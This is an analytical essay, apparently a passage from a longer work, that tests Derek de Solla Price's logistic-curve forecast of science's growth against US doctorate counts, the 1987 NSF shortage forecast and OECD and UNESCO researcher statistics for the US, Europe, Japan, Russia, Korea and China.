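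Price's third reason was diminishing returns. He estimated that the number of important discoveries doubled only every thirty years, while the scientific workforce doubled every ten to fifteen. Over thirty years, the workforce grew four to eight times while important discoveries only doubled, so each discovery took two to four times as many people. If cost rose as the square of the number of scientists, each discovery would cost at least eight times as much.

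A society that pays more and more for each discovery may decide to stop expanding science well before it has to, and Price thought it should. In *Science Since Babylon* he warned against sacrificing everything else people value to let science grow unchecked for one or two more doublings. Doubling the ceiling of a logistic curve delays the slowdown by only one doubling period, so even a huge national effort would postpone it by just ten or fifteen years.

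Diminishing returns can also speed up recruitment, because a government or company that wants discoveries at the old pace has to hire more scientists when each one finds less. Whether falling productivity slows or speeds up recruitment depends on how badly governments and companies want the results, which Price's statistics don't measure.

In *The Step to Man*, the physicist John R. Platt (1965) extended the argument beyond science. He held that travel, communications, weapons and population were all approaching limits, and that the slowing of growth might become one of the main social facts of the next thirty years. He cited Price and Stevan Dedijer of the University of Lund, who had both argued that American research spending was already "past the middle of the S-curve". Platt expected this spending to settle not far above 3 per cent of national resources.

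Platt's plateau is a limit on science's share of national resources, whereas fruit flies in a bottle reach a limit on their total number. If research keeps a constant 3 per cent of the national product, its budget grows as fast as the economy. If scientists remain a constant fraction of workers, their number grows as fast as the labour force. In either case, levelling off would mean slower growth, and the scientific workforce would keep growing as long as the country did.

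### Locating the ceiling

It is very hard to tell from the early part of a logistic curve where it will level off. Suppose two countries each start with 1,000 scientists and would double that number every ten years if nothing restrained them, but one has a ceiling of 1 million and the other has a ceiling of 10 million.

| Year | Unrestrained growth | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 10 million |
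|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 8,000 | 7,900 | 8,000 |
| 50 | 32,000 | 31,000 | 31,900 |
| 70 | 128,000 | 114,000 | 126,000 |
| 100 | 1,024,000 | 506,000 | 929,000 |
| 130 | 8,192,000 | 891,000 | 4,503,000 |

After fifty years the two workforces differ by 3 per cent, less than the uncertainty in most counts of scientists. After seventy years they differ by 10 per cent, which is when a careful statistician would first suspect that the ceilings were different. By year 130 one country has five times as many scientists as the other.

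A tenfold error in the ceiling shifts the midpoint by 3.3 doublings, or 33 years at the American rate and 50 at the European. That is small compared with three centuries of growth, which is why Price could be confident that the end was near by historical standards. But for a forecast that something will happen within 30 to 45 years, the shift is as long as the forecast period.

A real example is the logistic curve for the population of the United States that Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed published in 1920, fitted to the censuses from 1790 to 1910. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* returned to it twenty years later. The curve gave about 136 million people for 1940, and the census counted 132 million, a good result for a forecast thirty years beyond the data. But the curve had a ceiling of about 197 million, which the country passed in the late 1960s on its way to 331 million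 in 2020. A close fit to thirteen censuses had not been enough to find the ceiling, and the error in 1940 wrongly suggested that the curve's ceiling was too high.

Unlike Pearl and Reed, Price believed that he could already see growth falling below the exponential trend. With his dates, the logistic curve implies that the American scientific workforce grew 2.3-fold between 1950 and 1965, compared with 2.8-fold if it had doubled every ten years. But steady growth of 5.8 per cent a year, with no ceiling, also produces a 2.3-fold rise. At that rate the workforce doubles every twelve years, within the ten to fifteen years that Price regarded as normal. Fifteen years of data therefore could not distinguish the start of saturation from an ordinary change in the growth rate.

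Price also assumed the shape of the curve. The logistic is symmetrical, so the climb from 12 to 50 per cent of the ceiling takes as long as the climb from 50 to 88. This follows from the rule that the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. The rule is plausible for flies that share a bottle, but there is no particular reason to expect it to describe the hiring of scientists. Suppose the slowdown depended on the fourth power of that fraction, because employers noticed no shortage until it was acute. The workforce would still be growing at 94 per cent of its unconstrained rate at half the ceiling and at 34 per cent at nine-tenths, so the country would get almost no warning. If governments economised early instead, growth could decline gradually for a century. Price did add the condition that the process be "reasonably normal", and the three-doubling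 rule holds only if it is.

### One S-curve after another

According to The New York Review of Books, Price described two things that can happen near the middle of the curve instead of a smooth leveling off. The quantity may swing up and down, as mineral output has done when it neared its limit. Or conditions may change so much that a new curve starts from the old ceiling. Price called this escalation, and his example was the founding of European universities, which took off again on a new curve at the end of the Middle Ages.

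Particle accelerators show how far escalation can go. Platt noted that their energy had risen by a factor of 100,000 in 35 years, about tenfold every seven. He reported that many people doubted it could do so again in the next 35, because a single machine might take thousands of physicists and engineers ten years to build. The radio astronomer Ekers later wrote in *Big and Small* that each type of accelerator had levelled off, but the highest energy reached by any type had kept growing exponentially, by a factor of 10 billion in sixty years. If both counts begin with the first machines around 1930, the second 100,000-fold increase took about 25 years.

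Computers also kept improving. In 1965, Platt wrote that their designers could foresee a further improvement of ten or a hundred times but did not seem to expect another 100,000-fold gain within twenty years. That same year, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every one to two years. Ekers recounts that this growth continued for forty years. Doubling every eighteen months for that long multiplies the number by about 100 million. Platt had a sound physical reason for caution, since signals inside a computer cannot travel faster than light, but that limit still left a great deal of room for improvement.

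The comparison is weaker for people, because engineers can replace one kind of accelerator with another that works on a different principle, while a scientific workforce always consists of people who need years of training and a salary. Its ceiling can still rise if universities begin to admit groups they used to exclude, or if industries that never employed researchers begin to hire them. Price expected a similar pattern worldwide, with each developing country starting its own growth curve as an older one flattens. This can continue only while there are large populations that have supplied few scientists.

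Nobody could have told these outcomes apart while the first slowdown was under way. A country whose scientific workforce had stalled in 1975 might have reached its ceiling, been in one of the dips that Price saw in the mineral statistics, or been ten years from the start of another curve.

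## Doctorates awarded

In *The Big Crunch*, the Caltech physicist David Goodstein (1994) argued that the growth of science had already ended. American universities awarded about 10 physics doctorates a year in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. Growth then "stopped cold", he wrote, and the number stayed near 1,000 a year, whereas the old trend would have taken it to 10,000. Goodstein also extended Price's trend line for the number of journals, which reached one million in 2000, but only about 40,000 journals existed.

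Both comparisons overstate the shortfall. Price's line includes every journal ever founded, but the 40,000 are only those still publishing. If two of every three journals had closed, as Price estimated, the trend implied roughly 330,000 surviving journals, eight times the actual number rather than twenty-five times. An increase from 10 physics doctorates to 1,000 in seventy years is growth of 6.8 per cent a year. At that rate, the number would have reached about 4,800 in 1994 and not reached 10,000 until 2005.

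The number of physics doctorates did not stay quite level either. *Expansion, and contraction* (2007), a restatement of the argument, still put it at around 1,000 a year, but Mulvey (2009), in *Master's Degrees in Physics*, gave 1,460 for 2007. Mulvey (2026), in *Roster of Physics Departments with Enrollment and Degree Data, 2025*, counted a record 2,067 in the academic year 2024–25. That is still far below the figure of about 37,000 that the old exponential trend would have given.

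### The break in the early 1970s

The number of doctorates awarded across all fields broke from its trend at almost the same time. The National Science Foundation's 2006 history, *US Doctorates in the 20th Century*, puts the number awarded in 1900 at about 250. The government had reported 382, but scholars later found that about a third of those went to people who did their work off campus, or did no work at all, at universities without proper doctoral programmes. The later figures in the table come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients from U.S. colleges and universities*.

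| Period | Doctorates in first year | Doctorates in last year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1960 | about 250 | 9,733 | 6.3% | 11 years |
| 1960–1973 | 9,733 | 33,755 | 10.0% | 7 years |
| 1973–1985 | 33,755 | 31,295 | −0.6% | none |
| 1985–1998 | 31,295 | 42,636 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 1998–2024 | 42,636 | 58,131 | 1.2% | 58 years |

The growth rate of American doctorates rose from 5.6 per cent in 1960 to 14.6 per cent in 1970, and in 1974 the number awarded was falling. Price had expected growth to slow gradually towards a limit.

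Price also wrote in 1965 that American scientific manpower had been dropping below its old trend since about 1950. There is little sign of this among scientists with doctorates. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012), the historian of physics David Kaiser reports that the number of American scientists and engineers with a PhD grew 2.4-fold, from 45,000 in 1950 to 106,000 in 1963. Doubling every ten years would have given a 2.5-fold rise, and the logistic curve with Price's dates a 2.1-fold rise. For this group, the slowdown came later and much more suddenly than Price thought.

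Kaiser thinks a speculative bubble describes American physics better than a logistic curve. In a bubble, enthusiasm drives a quantity far above what anyone needs, and the fall is as steep as the rise. The number of physics doctorates awarded each year doubled every thirteen years on average between 1890 and 1941, and then every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. It peaked in 1971, at about 1,600 according to Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*, and had fallen by 47 per cent by 1980.

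Kaiser's main example of the hype behind the bubble is a misused statistic. In the 1950s Nicholas DeWitt, a Harvard specialist on Soviet education, found that the Soviet Union seemed to graduate two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. He warned at length against the comparison, partly because many Soviet students took their courses by mail. Newspapers and officials repeated the ratio without his warnings. The ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health taken together. In physics, the United States led by two to one.

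After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which supported about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year. Universities had been awarding only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

A bubble explains why physics doctorates fell so far after 1971, but not why they never returned to the earlier trend. If the number had doubled every thirteen years from 100 a year in 1930, it would have reached nearly 16,000 a year by 2025. Even at the slower pace of the 1930s, when Kaiser puts the doubling time at eighteen years, it would have reached about 3,900. Goodstein was therefore right that a long period of growth had ended, although the peak he measured from was partly the result of a scare.

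### Too few jobs or too little talent

Much of the money for the boom had come from the federal government, which began to cut back in 1969. The National Science Foundation says the government cut back because astronauts had reached the moon, the Vietnam War was straining the budget, and it was reducing its energy programmes. Federal money for university research fell and stayed low until 1975, and the government offered fewer fellowships. Graduate students in most fields had also lost their exemption from the military draft in 1968. Kaiser adds that auditors at the Department of Defense had begun to doubt whether basic research on campuses was worth what the military paid for it.

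University enrolment was also running out of room to grow. According to Goodstein, about 8 per cent of Americans went to college before the Second World War, and by 1994 more than half received some education after high school. That share had risen at least sixfold and could not double again. Once enrolment growth slowed, universities needed fewer new professors.

Even a modest slowdown in hiring severely affects new graduates. Suppose a profession has doubled every ten years and careers last forty years. The people retiring this year entered when the annual intake was a sixteenth of what it is now, so only one opening in sixteen replaces someone who is leaving. The other fifteen are new posts. If employers stop adding posts, fifteen-sixteenths of the openings disappear at once, even though nobody has lost a job.

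The physics job market collapsed in the late 1960s. Until the middle of the decade, the placement service of the American Institute of Physics registered more employers than applicants. By 1968 there were almost four applicants for every job, and in 1971 there were 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs. Professors still kept training students at a rate suited to rapid growth. Goodstein estimated that the average professor at a research university produced about 15 PhDs in a career. If the number of these professors is constant, only one of the 15 can become a professor at a research university.

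Demand set this limit. If the country had run out of talent, employers would have had trouble filling posts, as Price said they already did in the early 1960s. Instead, trained physicists could not find work. The decline also reached fields that did not depend on scientific ability. Doctorates in history fell by 39 per cent from their peak in the early 1970s to 1980, more than the fall in chemistry (31 per cent) or engineering (30 per cent). At one meeting of historians, 2,481 applicants competed for 188 positions.

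Price's argument about talent could still be correct in a weaker form. He held that a larger workforce would include a smaller proportion of good scientists, and counting degrees cannot test that. Goodstein believed that the best American students had been turning away from graduate school since about 1970 and foreign students had taken their places. But he thought the Americans stayed away because they had seen what was happening to jobs, so this loss of talent also began with the demand for scientists.

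When demand limits the number of doctorates, that limit changes with government budgets. Military research spending rose again in the 1980s, and the number of physics doctorates rose almost to its earlier peak, then fell again when the Cold War ended. Kaiser puts the second fall at 26 per cent by 2002, compared with 6 per cent for all fields. Weaker demand from employers was only part of the cause this time, since the National Science Foundation traced about half of the decline between 1994 and 2000 to a drop in the number of Chinese citizens who earned physics doctorates in the United States.

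Goodstein argued that doubling federal support for basic research would restore exponential growth for only a few years. At the old rate, one doubling took about ten years, so the growth would last about that long.

### The shortage that never arrived

Shortly before the second bust, the National Science Foundation warned of a shortage of scientists. In April 1987, its policy research division forecast that American universities would award a cumulative 692,000 too few bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010, or nearly 28,000 a year. Later versions of the forecast gave 675,000. Peter House, who ran the division, told Mervis in *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models* that the work started from the shrinking number of college-age Americans.

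Wells (1992), in *NSF Review*, testimony from Congress's auditing office, explained that the forecast's "shortfall" was the gap between a historical or expected number of degrees and the number now projected. It did not measure unfilled jobs. A country that has always trained 1,000 chemists a year, expects to train 900 from now on, and has jobs for 800 would have a shortfall of 100 chemists a year by this definition, even though 100 of its graduates would be out of work. Kaiser notes that the forecasters had left demand out of their study.

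Mervis reported in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* that Congress investigated whether politics had influenced the prediction. The National Science Foundation gave Congress the names of nine people who it said had reviewed the study. When auditors contacted them, eight said they had given no formal comments, and the ninth could not remember.

*Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1994) reports that experts later called the study "seriously flawed" and that many fields had a surplus of trained workers. In *Preparing Future Ph.D.'s For A Changing Job Market*, the chemist Richard Zare recalled that in 1989 the foundation had also projected a shortage of PhD scientists by the middle or end of the 1990s. Instead, the number of doctorates awarded each year across all fields rose by 24 per cent between 1989 and 1998. Kaiser describes double-digit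 unemployment among scientists and mathematicians with PhDs after the second bubble burst.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had more sensibly held that American schools and universities could supply enough scientists and engineers, because students respond to the job market. Engineering enrolments had risen, for example, when the semiconductor industry boomed in the late 1970s. But students who enter graduate school during a boom finish several years later, when the jobs may have gone, and their trouble finding work discourages the next group until employers run short again.

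In 2000 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that forecasters had been trying since the 1950s to predict the supply of and demand for doctoral scientists without success. It advised the National Science Foundation to stop issuing official forecasts. It particularly distrusted models that compare supply with a fixed need and leave out how students and employers react. Price's logistic curve has a similar weakness, since its growth rate depends only on how close the workforce is to a fixed ceiling.

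### Growth since the break

American universities have been training more scientists again, but the number is growing much more slowly than before 1973. They awarded 45,929 doctorates in science and engineering in 2024, 65 per cent more than in 2004, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. This is growth of 2.5 per cent a year, a rate at which the number doubles in 28 years. Women earned 54 per cent of the additional degrees.

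Science has also taken a growing share of all doctorates. Holton (1962), in *Scientific Research and Scholarship*, found that science accounted for 244 of the 505 American doctorates awarded in 1914, or 48 per cent, and for 57 per cent in 1959. The number of science doctorates grew about 22-fold between those years and the total grew about 19-fold, so most of the growth in science doctorates came from the expansion of graduate education as a whole, and little came from science's rising share.

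Since 2004 all the growth in doctorates has been in science and engineering. Doctorates in other fields fell by 15 per cent, and the share in science and engineering rose from 66 to 79 per cent. Holton's source may have defined science differently, so the rise from 57 per cent is uncertain, but the figures since 2004 use one definition. Even if every American doctorate awarded now were in science or engineering, the number in those fields would be only 27 per cent higher.

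Physics accounted for 9 per cent of science doctorates in both 1914 and 1959, but now accounts for a little over 4 per cent of those in science and engineering. Computer science grew from 2 per cent of all American doctorates in 2004 to 5 per cent in 2024. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported Goodstein's view that most scientific fields, with the possible exception of computer science, had reached full employment. Because physics's share has fallen, his graph of physics doctorates exaggerates the slowdown in American science as a whole, as Price's early work on single fields would suggest.

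American doctoral programmes also rely heavily on students from abroad. People on temporary visas earned 38 per cent of the science and engineering doctorates in 2024 and 61 per cent of those in computer science. Mulvey found that non-US citizens earned 45 per cent of the physics doctorates awarded in 2024–25, when the total reached a record. The number of first-year graduate students in physics fell by 7 per cent the following autumn, so the total may not stay this high.

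### Adding other countries

Price expected newer scientific countries to keep the world total growing after the leaders slowed, so his prediction cannot be tested with American degrees alone. Gastfriend's count of doctorates in five countries, which has doubled about every eighteen years since 1961, comes closer to a test. In his figures, American awards levelled off after 1971, but China began to make up the difference in the 1980s.

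His doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. The number of American doctorates awarded each year rose from 10,413 in 1961 to 50,943 in 2012, a doubling time of 22 years. From the 1973 peak to 2012, the doubling time is 66 years. Because the average from 1961 includes the whole post-Sputnik boom, it can make the sharpest break in the American record look like steady growth.

Another problem is that the straight lines Gastfriend drew to fill in the years before 1999 can overstate the early figures. For a country that awarded its first doctorate in 1919 and 10,000 of them in 1999, a straight line gives 5,250 for 1961. If awards had doubled every ten years before 1999, the figure for 1961 would be about 700. Gastfriend argued that the error was small because these countries awarded relatively few doctorates in 1999. But the United States awarded only about 10,000 in 1961, so an extra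 4,500 would inflate the starting total considerably and make later growth look too slow.

The true doubling time could therefore be shorter than eighteen years. A straight line also cannot show a boom or a break, so for most of the countries Gastfriend has evidence only for 1999 to 2012, which is too short to show saturation. His total supports Price's expectation that China would grow while the United States slowed, but it is a poor guide to the exact growth rate, and it leaves out Germany, France, Japan and Russia.

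### How a flat intake can feed a growing workforce

Doctorates measure how many new scientists are trained each year, and the total number of working scientists can keep rising for decades after that number levels off. The flat number of new physicists, which Goodstein took as a sign that science had stopped growing, is therefore not enough to show that it had.

Suppose the number of doctorates doubles every ten years and then freezes at F a year. Everyone who earns one works as a scientist for forty years. At the moment of the freeze, the stock consists of the last forty years of graduates. Their yearly numbers shrink by half with each decade one goes back, and adding them up gives:

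stock at the freeze = F × (10 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−4)) = 13.5F

From then on, F people join every year. The people who retire come from the small classes of forty years earlier, so for a long time far more scientists join than leave.

| Years after the freeze | Scientists at work | Retirements per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5F | 0.06F | 6.9% |
| 10 | 22.6F | 0.13F | 3.9% |
| 20 | 30.8F | 0.25F | 2.4% |
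| 30 | 37.2F | 0.50F | 1.3% |
| 40 | 40.0F | 1.00F | 0% |

The workforce would nearly triple even if the number of graduates each year did not rise. It would reach 2.5 times its original size after 24 years, the time between 1970 and Goodstein's talk. Goodstein said that the number of academic researchers in the United States had doubled over that period, and he credited a doubling of federal research funds. The money paid for the posts, but universities could have filled them without awarding more doctorates each year than in 1970.

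The American record resembles the example. Universities awarded about 440,000 doctorates in all fields from 1900 to 1973. In the forty years after the 1973 peak, they awarded 1.56 million, about three and a half times as many. The ratio is higher than in the example because awards began to rise again in the late 1980s.

The example gives an upper limit, because it assumes that every graduate finds a research job and keeps it for forty years. Many of the physicists who graduated in 1971 did not find research jobs, and some foreign graduates went home. If a tenth of working scientists leave each year, as Price estimated for publishing authors, a workforce that had been growing by 7 per cent a year would expand only 1.7-fold after a freeze. Most of that growth would come in the first twenty years.

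## Official counts of researchers

The number of scientists trained each year by American universities stopped growing in the early 1970s, but the number at work could have kept rising for decades afterwards. Governments survey working researchers directly, so their counts are the best test of Price's forecast. The American scientific workforce grew by 2.9 per cent a year between 1981 and 1995, far below the 7 per cent that Price had taken as normal and close to what his curve implied. But growth barely slowed after that, averaging 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2021.

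### What the series cover

The longest comparable series come from the OECD. *Indicators of S&T in selected countries* (2024), compiled by Japan's ministry of education and science (MEXT), reproduces them from 1981 for the United States, Germany, France and Britain, from 1991 for China and from 1995 for South Korea. *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 主要国・地域の科学技術・イノベーション政策動向* (2025), a survey of national research policies by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), extends most of them to 2021 or 2022. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics uses the same Frascati rules to count researchers worldwide, but its series, which Our World in Data republishes, starts only in 1996.

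The first figures come sixteen years after Price's 1965 forecast. They show how fast the workforce was growing in the 1980s, but not when growth slowed from its 1950s pace.

When China adopted the Frascati rules in 2009, its count of researchers fell from 1.59 million to 1.15 million in a single year. Chinese research was expanding quickly at the time, and if the number of researchers kept growing at its earlier rate of 11.5 per cent that year, the new definition excluded about 35 per cent of the people the old one had included. Comparing 2001 with 2011 without adjusting for the new definition gives growth of 5.9 per cent a year, but the true rate was probably closer to 10 or 11 per cent.

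South Korea widened its definition in 2007. The National Science Board's *Estimated number of researchers in selected regions or countries* (2018) notes that earlier Korean counts exclude the social sciences and humanities. The change mattered much less, since the total rose by 11 per cent in 2007, as it had the year before.

The American figures are partly estimates. According to *United States Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*, the data company CEIC's copy of the OECD's notes, the method changed in 1985. Since then, the counts outside business have included scientists and engineers with doctorates whose main work is research or managing it, plus graduate research assistants, counted at about half time. Hiring other research staff without doctorates at a university therefore doesn't raise the total. *How many researchers are there in the world?* (Ayan, Haak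 and Ginther, 2021) reports that international databases extrapolate the American figures from a baseline about twenty years old.

Japan's total depends heavily on whether researchers are counted as heads or as full-time equivalents. MEXT's *R&D personnel* (2024) gives 910,000 researchers by the national survey and 706,000 in full-time equivalents. Companies account for 531,000 in both counts. The whole difference comes from universities, where 342,000 people do the equivalent of about 138,000 full-time research jobs. Revisions to the factors used to convert heads to full-time equivalents lowered the Japanese total in 2008 and raised it in 2013 and 2018, according to CEIC's *Japan Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*.

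### Four decades of counts

The first table gives the number of researchers in thousands of full-time equivalents. A year in brackets marks a figure from a different date. EU-15 means the fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union before 2004, including Britain, France and Germany.

| | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 532 | 746 | 998 | 1,145 | 1,639 |
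| France | 86 | 130 | 177 | 249 | 334 |
| Germany | 128 (West only) | 242 | 264 | 339 | 462 |
| Britain | 127 | 128 | 182 | 251 | 296 (2017) |
| EU-15 | – | 828 (1995) | 1,016 | 1,432 | 1,813 (2018) |
| Japan | – | – | 652 (2003) | 657 | 705 |
| Russia | – | – | about 470 (2007) | about 445 (2013) | 397 (2020) |
| South Korea | – | 100 (1995) | 136 | 289 | 471 |
| China | – | 471 | 743 | 1,318 | 2,406 |
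| India | – | – | – | – | 342 (2018) |

The second table gives the annual percentage growth in these counts. Where a date differs from the column heading, the rate covers the years available. The last column gives researchers per 1,000 people in the labour force at the latest date in MEXT's figures, which falls between 2017 and 2022.

| | 1981–91 | 1991–2001 | 2001–11 | 2011–21 | Latest doubling time | Per 1,000 in labour force |
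|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 19 years | 9.2 |
| France | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 24 years | 11.1 |
| Germany | 4.1 (West, to 1989) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 22 years | 10.8 |
| Britain | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 26 years | 8.9 |
| EU-15 | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 21 years | 9.1 |
| Japan | – | – | 0.1 | 0.7 | 98 years | 10.2 |
| Russia | – | – | −0.9 | −1.6 | none | 5.3 |
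| South Korea | – | 5.2 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 14 years | 16.7 |
| China | – | 4.7 | 5.9 (about 10.6 without the break) | 6.2 | 12 years | 3.1 |

There is only one figure for India, so its growth rate cannot be calculated. India has 2.5 researchers per 10,000 inhabitants, compared with 45 in the United States. At the American ratio, it would have about 6.2 million researchers, more than the United States, China and the European Union had together in 2020–21.

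Growth was most regular in the EU-15, where the scientific workforce grew exponentially throughout the 23 years on record, by about 3.5 per cent a year, doubling about every twenty years. Growth in the individual countries was much less regular, but the total stayed steady because a stall in one country often coincided with a surge in another.

### The leading countries and Price's timetable

Price expected the slowdown to become severe in the leading countries between 1980 and 1995. The table compares actual growth with the logistic curve that his dates imply. On that curve, a country was at 12 per cent of its ceiling in 1950.

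| | Period | Growth on Price's curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1981–1995 | 1.40-fold | 1.50-fold |
| France | 1981–1995 | 1.44-fold | 1.77-fold |
| Britain | 1981–1995 | 1.44-fold | 1.15-fold |
| West Germany | 1981–1989 | 1.25-fold | 1.38-fold |
| United States | 1995–2021 | 1.26-fold | 2.06-fold |
| France | 1995–2021 | 1.51-fold | 2.21-fold |
| Britain | 1995–2017 | 1.44-fold | 2.03-fold |
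| Germany | 1995–2021 | 1.51-fold | 2.00-fold |

The forecast was fairly accurate for the United States up to 1995. Growth barely slowed in France, where the number of researchers rose by 4.2 per cent a year, compared with the 4.7 per cent that Price considered normal for Europe. West Germany's growth was similar until reunification added East Germany's researchers. The combined German workforce then shrank slightly, from 242,000 in 1991 to 236,000 in 1997.

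After 1995 the forecast failed in all four countries. The American workforce reached 1.64 million in 2021, compared with about 1 million on the forecast curve.

Britain comes closest to Price's "virtual breakdown". It had 127,000 researchers in 1981 and 131,000 in 1993. The number then rose to 249,000 by 2005, a doubling time of about thirteen years, slightly shorter than the fifteen Price considered normal for Europe. Both periods call for some caution, because MEXT notes that Britain's 1983 figure leaves out universities and that the figures from 1999 to 2010 are estimates. But the 2011 total, which is not marked as an estimate, is 251,000, so most of the rise must be real unless the early counts were far too low.

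Price had allowed that a new growth curve could start from an old ceiling, and Britain's record looks like an example. But a forecast that allows for this is very hard to refute, because if growth stops and then resumes, its defenders can say that the ceiling has moved.

The number of researchers in the United States rose by 43 per cent in the ten years after 2011. Someone looking at the figures in 2011 could easily have expected the number to level off. Growth had fallen in each successive decade, and the number had risen by only 5 per cent since 2003, a pattern that resembles the upper end of a logistic curve.

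More than half of that increase came after 2017, when the count rose from 1.30 million to 1.64 million in four years. Ayan and colleagues mention that the American statistical agency was introducing new surveys of employers, so better coverage may explain part of the jump. The number may have fallen since. Gresser (2026), in *The U.S. lost 20,000 scientific research jobs last year*, reports a fall in jobs at research organisations in 2025 equal to a little over 1 per cent of the 2021 workforce, though these jobs include support staff.

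### The research share

The argument about running out of people concerns researchers' share of the population, which could have levelled off even while their number grew with the population, but did not. Between 1981 and 2020, the number of researchers per 10,000 inhabitants rose from 23 to 45 in the United States. It also rose from 23 to 45 in Britain between 1981 and 2017, and from 15 to 49 in France between 1981 and 2021.

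JST's figures for researchers per 1,000 employed people show the same rise over a shorter period. The European Union's figure rose from 5.5 in 2003 to 9.7 in 2022, Germany's rose from 6.9 to 10.6 over the same years, and the United States' rose from 7.8 in 2003 to 10.6 in 2021. The American figure was slightly lower in 2016 than in 2009, and nearly all its growth since 2003 came in the last five years of the series.

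The newest figures go two years further. The OECD (2026) reports that researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of employment in the average member country between 2015 and 2024. Because both percentages are rounded, the true increase could be between about a quarter and a half. The average gives Luxembourg the same weight as the United States, but the OECD says that weighted averages show the same trend where it can calculate them.

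The 2 per cent of the American labour force that Price started from were trained scientific workers, many of whom did no research, so his figure is not directly comparable with these shares of about 1 per cent. Its nearest modern equivalent is the OECD's count by occupation. In 2024, science and engineering professionals made up 3.7 per cent of employment across OECD members, and software and other computing professionals another 3.1 per cent.

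Price's forecasts of 1961 and 1965 implied ceilings of about 4 and 8 per cent of the labour force. In the average OECD country, science and engineering professionals now make up nearly 4 per cent of the labour force, or nearly 8 per cent if computing professionals are included. If either ceiling were right, growth should almost have stopped. Yet between 2017 and 2024 the share of science and engineering professionals rose by 2 per cent a year, and the combined share by nearly 4 per cent a year. The comparison is loose, because occupational categories have changed since the 1960s, when the computing professions hardly existed, but it makes a ceiling of 4 per cent look implausible and one of 8 per cent only a little less so.

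### The latecomers

Price was right that countries which started later would grow faster. South Korea's workforce more than tripled between 2001 and 2021, and China's, measured by a single definition, doubled between 2009 and 2021. Neither matched the doubling every five years that Price had estimated for China in 1961. The fastest growth on record was in China from 2001 to 2008, at a rate that would double the count in about six and a half years.

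He was also right that no country would have close to a majority of the world's researchers. According to CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*, a university consortium's account of UNESCO's 2015 science report, the European Union had 22.2 per cent of them in 2013, China 19.1 per cent and the United States 16.7 per cent. By 2021 China had nearly one and a half times as many as the United States.

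China had 19 per cent as many researchers per employed person as the United States in 2009 and 30 per cent as many in 2021. If that ratio kept growing at the same annual rate, China would match the United States in about thirty years. The comparison depends on how each country distinguishes researchers from other research staff. The OECD reports that researchers make up 42 per cent of research personnel in China and 68 per cent in the average OECD or EU country. If China classified its staff as the average country does, it would report about 60 per cent more researchers.

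In 1995 South Korea had 22 researchers per 10,000 inhabitants and the United States had 30. By 2021 South Korea had 91, twice the American figure. Price described younger countries as slowing when they approached the level of older ones, which fits South Korea only partly. Its growth did fall, from 7.8 to 5.0 per cent a year, but at a level that no large Western country has reached.

### Japan

Japan is the clearest case of a research workforce that levelled off. Its number of full-time equivalent researchers grew by 0.4 per cent a year, from 652,000 in 2003 to 706,000 in 2022, and some of that growth came from the revised conversion factors. The number of researchers per 1,000 employed people barely changed over the same period, from 10.1 to 10.3. In the latest national survey, the Statistics Bureau of Japan counted 912,800 researchers, 0.6 per cent more than a year earlier.

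Japan's long plateau matches Price's prediction, and when it began, Japan had the highest share of the large economies in JST's table. But the level Japan reached cannot be a general limit, because France and Germany have since passed it and South Korea's share is more than 50% higher than Japan's.

Japanese research spending rose from 2.99 per cent of gross domestic product in 2003 to 3.41 per cent in 2022, while the number of researchers stayed almost constant, so a shortage of money is not an obvious explanation. According to MEXT, the number of people entering doctoral programmes fell from 18,232 in 2003 to 15,014 in 2023. Among those who were not already employed, it fell by 39 per cent. This suggests a shortage of people, but weak demand for researchers could also be the cause, because students avoid doctorates when they expect poor careers. Without figures on vacancies and pay, the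 counts fit either explanation.

Japanese employers used to neglect women as researchers but have since hired many more. The number of women researchers more than tripled, from 54,000 in 1993 to 183,000 in 2023, and their share of all researchers rose from 8 per cent to 18 per cent. Without this increase, the total number of researchers would have grown much less.

### Russia after the Soviet Union

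Price included the Soviet Union among the countries whose growth was already falling short. The OECD series cannot show whether he was right, because MEXT's Russian figures begin in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union broke up.

Russia spent about 0.7 per cent of its gross domestic product on research in 1993, compared with 2.2 per cent in Germany and 2.4 per cent in the United States. By 2003 its share had recovered only to 1.2 per cent. The number of researchers kept falling long after that. UNESCO's world shares imply about 470,000 in 2007 and 445,000 in 2013, and MEXT gives 397,000 for 2020, 16 per cent fewer than in 2007.

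A logistic curve flattens but never turns down, so Russia's decline is not saturation. Russia has 5.3 researchers per 1,000 people in its labour force, barely half the German share, so it is not near any ceiling that richer countries have met. The spending figures suggest that the state stopped paying for a large research system. The decline matters for Price's forecast mainly because it removed one of the countries he expected to lead, which held down the world total.

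### The world total

UNESCO counted 7.8 million full-time equivalent researchers worldwide in 2013, 21 per cent more than in 2007, which puts the 2007 total at about 6.4 million. UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* reports a further rise of 13.7 per cent between 2014 and 2018, to roughly 9 million. No comparable world totals exist for Price's time.

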